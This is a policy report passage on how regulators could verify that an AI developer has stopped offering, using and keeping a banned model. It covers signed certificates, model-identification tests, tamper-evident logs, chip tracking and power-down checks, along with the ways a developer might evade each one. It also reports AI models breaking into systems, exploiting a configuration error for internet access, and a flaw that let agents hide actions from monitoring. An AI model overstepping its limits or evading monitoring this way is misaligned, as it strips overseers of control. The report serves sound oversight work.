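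Checking whether a declaration is correct can still reveal that it is incomplete. In the early 1990s, the IAEA's findings in North Korea did not match the country's declaration, so inspectors asked for access to two more sites. An AI regulator could look for similar mismatches by comparing a developer's list of jobs with the work recorded on its chips. If the listed jobs account for only nine-tenths of that work, the list is incomplete.

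In the running example, the secret use takes place at declared sites, so the developer could hide the job only by leaving it off its list or labelling it falsely. Unlike a false label, an omission leaves inspectors no entry to examine. The certificate should therefore include a signed statement that the developer's lists are complete, so that leaving out a job makes that statement false.

### The certificate that Cambridge Analytica gave Facebook

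In 2014 and 2015 the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on about 30 million American Facebook users from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic who had collected it through a personality quiz. Facebook's rules prohibited the transfer. After a newspaper exposed it in December 2015, Facebook told both parties to delete the data, and Cambridge Analytica replied that it had.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission later sued Facebook for misleading investors about the affair. Its complaint (SEC, 2019) alleged that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica at first admitted to Facebook only that personality scores had been transferred. In June 2016 Kogan certified that he had also handed over names, birthdays, locations and some of the pages that users had "liked". Cambridge Analytica supplied a similar certificate in April 2017.

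Alexander Nix, a director of the group, signed it. It stated that the group had accounted for all the data and "permanently deleted and destroyed" it, including copies in backup storage. It was better drafted than most because it had a named signatory and explicitly claimed that the deletion was complete.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tested that claim with search warrants. Its investigators first entered the company's offices in March 2018, almost a year after Nix signed. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) reports that they seized several servers that had been disconnected from the company's systems. They would not have had access to those servers under the on-site inspection that Cambridge Analytica had proposed instead. The investigators also had evidence of copies on systems outside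 the company, and the ICO thought this might cast doubt on the accuracy of the deletion certificates.

The ICO (2020) gave its final account in a letter to Parliament, after reviewing 31 servers, 42 laptops and other computers, and 700 terabytes of data. It reported that the group's staff had searched the servers by keyword in early 2016 and deleted what they found. Around the time Nix signed, they ran scripts to delete more data from linked databases and backups. So the group still held some of the data long after it first told Facebook the data was gone. As outside scrutiny grew, the staff were confused about how well the deletion had worked.

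None of this proves that Nix lied. Kogan had shared data with other organisations, so some of the outside copies may never have been under Cambridge Analytica's control. Having to sign the certificate may even have prompted the extra deletions, which happened at about the same time.

The wording also left a gap, because the passage that the ICO quotes covers data received from Kogan and his company but does not mention models built from it. Mother Jones' *The British Government Still Has No Idea Who Is Using the Facebook* (2018) reported that advertising tools based on the data might have survived. An AI developer could exploit a similar gap by sealing the named weights and keeping a distilled version.

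### Grok's image restrictions

Outsiders can test a claim about a public service much faster. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is also available on his social network, X. In January 2026, after a backlash over Grok's sexualized images of real people, X announced that it had restricted the function. The British broadcaster LBC noted that X had not said in its statement whether people could still make such images in a separate app, Grok Imagine, and post them on X. Guardian reporters uploaded photographs of fully clothed women to Grok Imagine and asked the app to show them in bikinis, and it produced short videos of the women undressing.

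In a larger test, nine Reuters reporters gave the chatbot a series of prompts, some of which explained that the person in the photograph had not consented, and it continued to produce sexualized images (Reuters, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* gives the Reuters counts as 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could be chance. Comparable systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests, so the restriction was technically feasible.

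X's claim was partly true. Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualized images in the same volume, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, although the news site MediaNama found that the account still undressed women in some photographs. The restriction seems to have reduced the most visible output while leaving the private chatbot and the app largely unchanged. Anyone who took the announcement to cover all of Grok would have been badly misled.

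A think tank analysed what Grok's users had generated in mid-January. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reported that the overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weaker evidence about the restrictions than the reporters' tests, because the results also depend on what users asked for, and not all sexual images break a rule.

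The reporters needed only accounts and some photographs, but the ICO needed warrants and more than two years. The regulator in the running example faces the harder kind of test, because it still has to check internal use.

### What makes a certificate informative

Readers could think both companies' statements covered more than they did. A regulator can prevent this by writing the certificate itself, using statements that an inspector could disprove if they were false.

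| Vague statement | Testable statement |
|---|---|
| We have stopped using the model. | Since the end of day 28, Coordinated Universal Time, no computer that we own, rent or control has loaded the listed weights or any version trained from them. |
| We have secured the weights. | We have sealed the 14 copies in Annex A, and we control no other copy. |
| Customers no longer have access. | We closed each route in Annex B at the time shown, and there were no other routes. |
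| Our records are available. | Annex C contains the record of every job at all 20 sites from day 0 to day 30. |

The annexes make lying about compliance harder. A one-page letter needs only one false sentence, but to falsify a month of job records, a violator has to alter them at two sites and keep them consistent with the power bills, the staff accounts and the inventory it filed on day 5. That takes more people, any of whom may reveal the lie. An honest developer already has the records, so attaching them takes little work beyond removing private information.

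#### Who signs

The chief executive has the authority to make staff answer questions but cannot know firsthand what is running at 20 sites. Site managers know more about their own sites but have less power. The regulator can ask each manager to sign for one site and the executive to sign for the whole. Suppose a developer is cheating at two sites, and the executive and the two managers there each have an independent 30% chance of refusing to sign. Only about 34% of such developers would obtain all three signatures, and a full set would raise the regulator's belief that the developer had complied to 92% instead of 85%. The real gain would be smaller, because a developer that plans to cheat can put willing people in charge of those sites.

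If signatories are liable only for statements they know to be false, they have a reason not to ask questions. Nix signed for "all" the data at a company where staff later doubted their own deletions. The certificate should therefore describe the enquiries behind it, including who searched for copies, where and how. Making signatories liable even for innocent errors would be worse, because careful managers at honest companies would refuse to sign, and the regulator would learn less from a refusal than from a certificate.

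#### Correcting a certificate

An executive can honestly certify compliance on day 30, only for an engineer to discover on day 40 that a forgotten script has been calling the model every night. A duty to correct the certificate makes it a violation to keep quiet about the discovery. Without that duty, the executive can say nothing and point out that the original statement was honest.

A penalty for the false statement itself, like the one ZTE faced, also helps the regulator. To prove such a violation, the regulator needs only one copy that was declared sealed but was open, or one customer who still had access after the closing time in the annex. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let officials take testimony under oath, and they could ask an executive to swear to statements like those in the table.

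#### A discount for confessing

The same bill doesn't say how much a developer would save by confessing. In 1994 the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out how large such a discount should be. Violators who report themselves should pay slightly less than the fine they would face on average if they stayed silent. This gives them a reason to report while making violations hardly more attractive, and the regulator doesn't have to find them.

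Leniency for developers that confess depends on credible inspections. In the running example, the fine for confessing has to be lower than the expected fine for staying silent, or nobody will confess. It also has to be at least the $10 million a day that secret use is worth, or a developer could cheat for a month, confess and keep a profit. If the probability of detection is 50%, the expected fine is $10 million a day, which leaves no room between the two limits. If the probability rises to 60%, the expected fine becomes $12 million a day, and the regulator could charge developers that confess $11 million.

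The discount for reporting a violation can be much larger when the violation was accidental. A developer gains almost nothing from a forgotten script, so the regulator can set a very small fine for reporting one without making it profitable to leave scripts running. For both deliberate and accidental violations, the discount should expire soon after the developer discovers the violation, and before inspectors ask about it. Otherwise a developer would wait to see how close the inspectors came before reporting it.

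### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer and autumn of 2026 were voluntary, so neither company had to certify that it had complied. The pauses are still the closest recent examples of leading developers claiming to have stopped internal work.

| Pause | What the company said it stopped | What continued | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment; its largest planned run; research use of leading models that could run code or reach the internet | Smaller-scale training; public services | In stages; the largest run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August |
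| Anthropic, July and August | Outside cybersecurity tests; higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks; internal evaluations for a short time | Other training; public services | Mostly by 31 August, with some higher-risk training environments still paused |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work on less capable models; public services | 1 October |

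According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the two-week pause OpenAI announced in August applied to models intended for deployment. Read literally, that excludes research models the company never planned to release. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also stopped some research use of its models, then restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed jobs one by one before letting them resume. These steps may have been sensible, but an outsider could not have worked out from the announcement how much of OpenAI's computing had stopped on any given day.

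Anthropic was more explicit about what had restarted. A Russian technology site's summary, *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), says that external cybersecurity tests had resumed under new practices. The remaining environments would stay off until someone had reviewed them by hand or the company had updated a classifier that blocks suspicious actions. An inspector with a list of the environments could check these conditions.

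OpenAI set a vaguer condition for ending its September pause. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Only OpenAI could judge whether it was confident. Early coverage linked the pause to AI agents' behaviour on government websites, but later reports attributed it to a research model that had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

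ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, so for about three weeks anyone relying on the September announcement could have believed that training was still paused. OpenAI broke no commitment, because it had not promised to announce the restart. To avoid the same gap, a regulator has to require notice before work resumes.

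#### Whether anyone confirmed them

No outside body has publicly confirmed any of the three pauses. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their review concerned security, so it would not have established whether a training run had stopped. Anthropic also planned an independent review with METR, but that review was to cover the incidents in which its models had broken into real systems.

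The lack of confirmation is not evidence that the companies misled anyone. Nobody outside the companies was responsible for checking whether training had stopped, so their claims would have gone unconfirmed whether or not they were true. If an evaluator working inside a company had seen the job records and then declined to confirm the pause, that would be some evidence against the company's claim.

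There are also reasons to give these claims somewhat more weight than a routine press release. Announcing a pause meant admitting to a problem, and Axios noted that Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had been costly and had delayed research. But both companies were under pressure from lawmakers and stood to gain from looking careful. The technology site tbreak reported that Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release". She has a point about the form of these claims, since neither company published records that would let a sceptic test them.

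OpenAI's new procedures could produce such records. According to Fortune, when the company's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI logs the time of each alert and pause, an outsider could compare those times with the chips' activity.

A further pause is even harder to assess, because a postponement is measured against the company's own schedule. In December, InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by six weeks, from November to January 2027. The Russian-language site attributes this to an essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and also says the company now waits 14 days after training a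 model before using it to speed up further development. Other outlets have yet to corroborate the report. Even if the report is accurate, an inspector with access to every chip in November could have confirmed that the run had not started, but would have needed the company's earlier planning documents to confirm that it had been due to start then.

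## Checking that a model is no longer offered, used or kept

On day 31 of the running example, the regulator has a signed certificate with three annexes, and its inspectors can start testing them. The easiest claim to check is that customers have lost access, and the hardest is that no other copy of the weights exists.

### Looking for remaining public access

The simplest way to check that a model is off the market is to try to buy it. Officials open accounts on the developer's website, its programming interface and each cloud platform that carried the model, then request the model under its current name and any older ones. These should look like ordinary customers' accounts, because a developer that recognised the regulator's accounts could block only those. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, commonly reserves the right in its orders to have officials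 pose as consumers.

If an order covers only one market, such as the EU, the developer has to decide who counts as an EU customer. It might go by the user's internet address, billing country or phone number. To find out which of these the developer uses, testers need local payment cards and connections in several countries. If the developer checks only the internet address, anyone can get around the block with a VPN. The order should specify whether checking only the address is acceptable.

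Officials can't use new accounts to detect access that a developer has quietly kept open for existing customers. Suppose the developer had 10,000 business customers and still serves 50 of them. If officials contact 200 of the 10,000 at random, they have about a 64% chance of reaching at least one of the 50. Their chance of learning about the access is lower, because customers who benefit from it may not admit to having it.

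Resellers complicate the search. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that sell access to leading models in places where the developers don't offer it. The services don't document where that access comes from, and anonymous individuals ran 15 of them. If such a service still advertises the banned model on day 31, it may have a working route to it, or it may be selling something else under that model's name. The second would defraud customers, but it would not show that the developer broke the order.

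### Identifying the model behind a service

To tell these cases apart, the regulator needs a test of which model is answering. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used LLMmap, which sends a service chosen questions and compares the answers with stored answers from known models. They applied it to eight advertised models at each of three resellers, and in 11 of the 24 cases the closest match was not the advertised model. At two resellers, the model sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 answered most like GLM-4-9B, a small model whose weights are public.

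The researchers also tried the method on six services whose true model they knew, three of which had substituted a different model for the one they advertised. They used 100 queries for each service. The method wrongly flagged a service running the advertised model in 3% of decisions and missed a substitute in 5%. The researchers caution that passing the test does not prove that a service is authentic.

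#### An old model under a new name

A developer could also relaunch the banned model as a new product, perhaps after some further training. The regulator then has to establish that two models are related, which is a different problem from showing that a service has swapped one for another. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, describe a test for this that uses multiple-choice questions. They keep only the questions that meet three conditions:

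- The original model picks the same answer however they order the options.
- It prefers that answer by a wide margin.
- The answer is wrong, and unrelated models rarely choose it.

They then put these questions to the suspect model and count how often it makes the same mistakes as the original. In one example, a model derived from the original agreed with it on 39 of 40 selected questions, while an unrelated model agreed on 10. With randomly chosen questions, the figures were 32 and 21, so most of the test's ability to tell the two models apart comes from choosing the questions well.

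Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs when set to flag 1% of unrelated ones. Even a 1% error rate matters when a regulator tests many services. If it tests 200 services and four secretly run the banned model, it can expect to catch three or four of them and wrongly flag about two others. Roughly a third of its flags would be wrong, so a flag would be enough to justify an inspection but not a fine.

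A match can also have a lawful explanation. Developers often build several products from the same base model, and Stemma would probably flag all of them as related to the banned model. The regulator should therefore test the developer's permitted models too, and ask for the training history of any that match.

The evidence on relatedness comes mostly from models much smaller than those a shutdown order would target. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) examined more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Their test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it identified as derived actually were. They expect it to detect fewer derived models after heavy retraining. Neither they nor the Stemma researchers tested a developer that was trying to escape detection.

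#### Mixing two models

A provider trying to hide its use of an old model could send most requests to the new model and only some to the old one. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The tester needs the weights of the model that the service claims to run, and uses them to calculate how improbable each answer would be if that model had written it. After correcting for ordinary differences in settings, the tester counts the answers that are still too improbable.

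When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. Detection was much less reliable in the four combinations where the substitute was an earlier release of the same size, with rates from zero to 69%. These combinations most resemble a developer hiding a withdrawn model behind its successor. Doubling the number of requests helped in three of them and made no difference in the one where the rate was zero.

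#### Collecting answers before the withdrawal

The regulator can prepare for some tests only while the model is still available. Fang, Feng and colleagues (*KBF*, 2026) ask a model for obscure numerical facts and store the answers it gives consistently, including the wrong ones. Later they put the same questions to a suspect service. Using between 105 and 681 questions per model, they caught all 155 substitutions they considered commercially plausible. They raised no false alarms in 16 trials with honest services, or in a later round of 28 trials with newer models. One audit cost about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra.

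The test doesn't require the weights, but someone has to collect the original model's answers first. In the running example, officials should collect them before day 14, when outside access ends. After day 28, they would need to approve an exception to the ban on loading the weights to get them.

Zero errors in 44 trials is encouraging but compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 7%. Estimates of the older tests' accuracy also vary widely. Fang and colleagues found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest services, about ten times the rate in the reseller study. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test that compares the overall pattern of two services' answers. In the KBF trials, this test wrongly flagged 29 of 30 honest services that used different instructions and settings. When *API-TAIL* adjusted it to tolerate such differences, it stopped raising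 false alarms but never detected a substitution rate of 10%.

Each of these comparisons comes from people presenting a rival method, so none shows conclusively which test is best. A regulator can measure the error rates itself by running its chosen test on the developer's services before the deadline, when it knows which model is behind each service. It should also keep its questions private and replace them often. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider might recognise an audit and treat its questions differently.

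These tests cannot detect the secret use in the running example. A developer that closed its public service but kept the model running at two sites would pass all of them, just as a compliant developer would. The regulator's confidence that the developer has complied therefore stays at 85%, where it was after the regulator received the certificate.

### Records of internal use

Inspectors can learn about internal use from several kinds of evidence. The developer controls most of it.

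| Evidence | What it can show | Who controls it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which accounts called the model, and when | The developer | Calls that bypass the logged route |
| Deployment records | Which model each server was set up to run | The developer | A copy that someone loaded by hand or renamed |
| Internal billing | How much computing each team used | The developer | Work charged to another project |
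| Cloud invoices | How much computing the developer rented, and where | The cloud provider | Which model ran on it |
| Staff interviews | What people used for their work after day 28 | Each employee | Employees who lie or do not know |

Inspectors learn most by comparing these sources. Suppose the access log shows that one team stopped calling the banned model on day 28, but the team's computing bill did not fall. The team may have switched to a permitted model of similar size. If so, the deployment records should list that model on the team's servers, and the engineers should be able to name it and describe how it differs from the old one. If the engineers describe a replacement that the records place on other servers, the mismatch is worth investigating, though it could still be a clerical error.

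Interviews work best when the questions are specific. An engineer asked whether they complied with the order can simply say yes, but one asked which model wrote a particular piece of code on day 33 must either tell the truth or invent a story that fits the project's records and colleagues' accounts. Baker and colleagues count finding such inconsistencies among the main benefits of interviews, but they add that the method depends on how well the people involved can lie. Some engineers may also not know which model an internal tool uses, so a sincere answer can be wrong.

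*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, and several would suit a ban on using a model. One is to station full-time auditors inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who attends engineering meetings would notice if people kept mentioning results from a model that was supposed to be off. Another option is monitoring software on work devices, which collects more evidence but intrudes on everyone who uses them. Scher also suggests search warrants, because researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments and so tend to leave written records.

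#### Logs that reveal later changes

A developer that controls its own logs can edit them before inspectors arrive, but tamper-evident logging makes such edits detectable. Whenever the system adds an entry, it calculates a short fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to the regulator each evening, inspectors can later recalculate the whole chain and compare it with the values they received. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the contents of the log. Each is typically 32 bytes, so a month of them fits in less than a kilobyte.

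Protecting log entries from tampering works only after someone has written them. It cannot reveal a server that never sent its activity to the log, or a job that staff mislabelled from the start. A developer that starts protecting its logs on day 0 could also invent a harmless history and protect that.

Logging that started months before the order is much more useful. The developer did not yet know which model the regulator would ban, so it had little reason to falsify entries about that model. The log also covers normal use and the first hours after the order. Legislators would have to require such logging in advance from every large developer, including those that never receive an order. The cost is modest, because these companies already keep logs for security and billing.

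### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

Inspectors cannot find an unlisted copy by checking the listed ones, so they would have to search for it. They could search every machine the developer owns and still miss a copy on a storage drive in an employee's home. Many companies also automatically back up their systems to other buildings, and the people who train models may not know where all the backups are.

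Inspectors can at least test an inventory of copies by comparing it with transfer records, backup schedules and the list of servers that have run the model. If the model ran at 12 sites but the inventory lists copies at only 11, the developer has to explain what happened to the copy at the missing site.

Before inspectors watch an engineer destroy a copy, they should check the file's fingerprint against the inventory. Otherwise the developer could destroy a worthless file of the same size instead. Shredding is the safest method for drives that may keep fragments of old data, and the hardware is cheap compared with the value of the model.

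If the developer seals a copy instead, inspectors can return every few months to confirm that the file is intact and unopened, but the developer has to pay for storage and security for as long as the order lasts.

Destroying an encryption key is the only one of these methods that can disable copies nobody listed. If the developer has encrypted the weights since it trained them, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. It does not work if a second key exists, and it does not affect copies that someone decrypted and saved. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, warns against relying on this method when a device held the data unencrypted before encryption began. Inspectors therefore need records of how the developer handled the weights from the beginning. Destroying the key, like deleting the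 weights, should require the regulator's written permission.

This evidence can make a hidden copy less likely, and the developer may deserve credit for providing it. But even an honest developer cannot prove that no copy exists. Instead of requiring that proof, a fairer order would require the developer to account for every copy it knows about, report any it finds later, and never load any of them.

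### The FTC's orders to delete models

The FTC has ordered companies to delete models built with data they had no right to use. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, had used its customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The FTC's 2021 order gave it 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from biometric information about the app's users. The company had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

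In 2022 a settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built with children's data. Their weight-loss app had collected the data without proper parental consent. They also paid a $1.5 million penalty.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. A 2023 order gave it 45 days to delete the photos and any models derived from them, and again required a sworn statement. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies that had received the photos to delete them and any models built from them, and had to demand written confirmation.

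Unlike the certificate that Cambridge Analytica gave Facebook, these orders name the models as well as the data. They also cover models developed only partly from the data, so a company cannot keep a model on the grounds that most of its training material was lawful.

FTC orders usually let officials demand further sworn reports, inspect records and interview staff. The agency has not published an account of any inspection that tested these three deletions, though it may have checked in private. It sometimes returns to a company, but this can take a long time. When it acted against Rite Aid in 2023, it also alleged that the company had violated a 2010 order on data security.

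Sworn statements may be adequate for the FTC's purpose, which is to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had, because a forgotten copy on an old backup drive earns a company nothing. Relying on them is riskier when a regulator has banned a model because it is dangerous, since a forgotten copy could do serious harm once someone finds it.

#### Deleting a model and making it forget

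A company may offer to make its model "unlearn" the unlawful data instead of deleting the model. The most reliable way is to train it again without the data, which can cost almost as much as the original training. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights until the model behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. The company then keeps a working model, and the regulator has to decide whether the data's influence has been sufficiently removed.

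Unlearning, which adjusts a model to remove the influence of particular data, is harder to check than deletion of a known copy. Inspectors can ask the model about the data, but if it fails to answer, they may simply have asked the wrong questions. The adjustment may also affect unrelated abilities. When Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code, they could detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. They suggest that such side effects could be a problem for unlearning.

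In the running example, unlearning would not satisfy the order, because the adjusted model is still a version trained from the listed weights. If the danger comes from one ability, the regulator could allow the adjusted model back after tests, but it would have to change the order to do so.

### Models whose weights are already public

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. An order to the developer then has much less effect. It can require the developer to stop using the model and take down the official download page, but it cannot disable copies on other people's computers.

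A developer can lose control of a model even if it publishes the weights only briefly, as happened with Microsoft's WizardLM-2. Researchers at the company published the weights in April 2024 and withdrew them soon afterwards, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the files, and they posted copies online, as the licence allowed. Commercial services also began to offer the model, so customers could use it without downloading anything. The model remained available even though Microsoft had every reason to want the withdrawal to work and there was no secret use to uncover.

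A regulator can still order websites to remove the files and commercial services to stop running them. For a popular model, this means dealing with many companies in several countries. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services, operated by nine companies, that each ran one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Taking down Meta's download page would not have stopped any of these services from working.

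Public weights make it easier to find services that run the model. Officials can download the model themselves and collect its characteristic answers without the developer's help. They can then test any service that might be running it, in most cases for less than a dollar. They can also compare the fingerprints of files on download sites with the original's, which will find exact copies but not altered ones.

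These measures make the model harder to obtain and may keep it out of most businesses. They do little to stop someone who already has the file from running it on a private computer, where there is no public service to test.

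## Checking that computing has stopped

A regulator that cannot find every copy of a model can still try to control the computers that would run it. It can order the developer to power them down, or it can let them stay on but forbid one use, as the order in the running example does. A power-down is far easier to check, because nobody has yet shown how to reliably detect one forbidden job at a busy data centre whose owner wants to hide it.

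In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated how long each method would take to get ready. The table gives their estimates for the main methods.

| Method | What it measures | What it cannot show | Time to get ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-down | Whether the chips draw electricity | Computing at other sites | Under 1 year |
| Chip registry and physical counts | How many chips there are, and where | What the chips are doing | Under 1 year |
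| Satellite images | Buildings and their cooling equipment | Whether a data centre does AI work | Under 1 year |
| Limits on network traffic | Data passing between groups of chips | Which model a group is running | Under 1 year |
| Fences, cameras and gate checks | Chips entering or leaving | What the chips inside compute | Under 2 years |
| Comparison with recorded power use | Whether chips behave as they did during approved work | What an unfamiliar job is | Under 2 years |
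| Location signals from chips | Rough distance from known servers | What the chip is doing | 2 to 4 years |
| Re-running declared training | Whether the declared job took place | Whether other jobs ran too | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure device beside each chip | The chip's operations or memory | Anything on chips without one | 2 to 5 years |

They rated the last two as moderately feasible and the rest as highly feasible. The estimates date from November 2024 and assume that governments are determined to cooperate. They also assume that the cheater is a state with billions of dollars to spend, so some methods may work sooner against a company.

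### Computers that are switched off

A chip that is off draws almost no electricity, so inspectors know in advance what their meters should read. Suppose a site with 10,000 AI chips normally draws 10 megawatts, and its lights, alarms and offices still use 100 kilowatts after the chips are turned off. Secretly restarting 100 chips would add about 100 kilowatts and double the reading. While the site is running normally, those 100 chips account for only 1% of its power use, and the reading may change by more than that when customer demand rises.

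A developer that must keep its computers off can't hide forbidden computing among permitted computing, because none is permitted. It also has less reason to keep inspectors out, since they can check that a machine is off without seeing any code, weights or customer data.

A meter covers only the cable it is attached to. Many data centres have backup generators, so inspectors have to trace every source of power before they rely on a reading. They also need to know what happens after they leave. They can unplug each rack (a cabinet of servers), put a numbered seal over the socket, record the chips' serial numbers and point a camera at the row. Someone can still plug the rack back in, but the broken seal will show it. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial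 Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary.

Intact seals are good evidence that the sealed chips have not run since the last visit. They provide no evidence about chips the developer moved out beforehand or computers it rents elsewhere.

Powering down is also expensive. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes it as a last resort for states that do not trust other kinds of monitoring, because they would lose the economic benefits of running the models they already have. The draft treaty would require it wherever inspectors could not otherwise be sure what the chips were doing. In the running example, switching off all 20 sites would stop every other service the developer runs on them. Switching off only the chips that ran the banned model would not be enough, because the developer could load it onto the others. A full power-down makes most sense in an emergency, or for a few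 days while inspectors count the chips and secure the records.

#### The gas turbines in Memphis

Thermal images let outsiders test a claim that a machine is off without entering the site. xAI, the maker of Grok, used gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that objected to the pollution, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines. The city's mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 were on and the company was storing the rest there. The group then published thermal images showing 33 turbines giving off heat.

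The images contradicted the mayor's figure but did not show why the two differed. He may have repeated what someone told him, or the company may have started more turbines after he spoke. A regulator can avoid this ambiguity by asking for a dated statement about each machine and taking the images on the same day.

The same approach would work well for a power-down order, since a data centre that has shut down should not give off megawatts of heat. It would be little use in the running example. A hot turbine shows that someone is generating electricity, but not whether the chips are running a banned model or a permitted one. A cold turbine does not show that the chips are off, because the site may be using grid power. The turbines were also unusually easy to check because they stood outdoors and released hot exhaust, whereas the heat from a few racks leaves a building through the same cooling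 system as the heat from everything else.

### Finding computers the regulator does not know about

Inspectors can seal only the computers they have found. To find the rest, a regulator can track chips from the factory or search for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both but relying mainly on tracking chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. Buildings are harder to search for. A cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of data centres worldwide can supply that much. Scher and Thiergart think looking for data centres may be enough in a domestic case.

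#### Chip inventories and purchase records

Inspectors can compare the number of chips they count with the number the developer has bought. If sellers' records show 100,000 and inspectors find 97,000, the developer has to account for 3,000. It may have resold them, returned them as faulty or put them in a warehouse, and there should be a record in each case. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose recording every transfer from the factory onwards and checking who the buyers are. That would also help catch a developer that buys through another company.

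These records work best for new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these as well, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

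A count also misses computers that the developer rents. The regulator would have to ask cloud providers for their customer records, and those records would not name a developer that rented through a front company.

#### Satellite images and electricity records

Satellites can find a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment, but the smaller the site, the more that equipment looks like what other buildings have. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, which measures sites by the number of H100s that would provide the same computing capacity. The power figure for the largest site is scaled up from theirs.

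| Size in H100s | Power needed | What is visible from outside | Chance of finding it if nobody disguises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A huge building with its own power infrastructure | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

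The drop below 10,000 chips is based largely on one test. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in his sample that drew more than 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four is a very small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But the table assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If an owner is, they cannot rule out undiscovered sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

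Electricity companies' records can also help investigators find data centres, which use a large and steady amount of power. So do cold stores, paper mills, some hospitals and cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States has at least 137. Investigators can therefore use the records to choose which buildings to visit, but not to identify AI work. The records also don't include power that a site generates for itself, as xAI's site in Memphis did, though its generators were easy to see.

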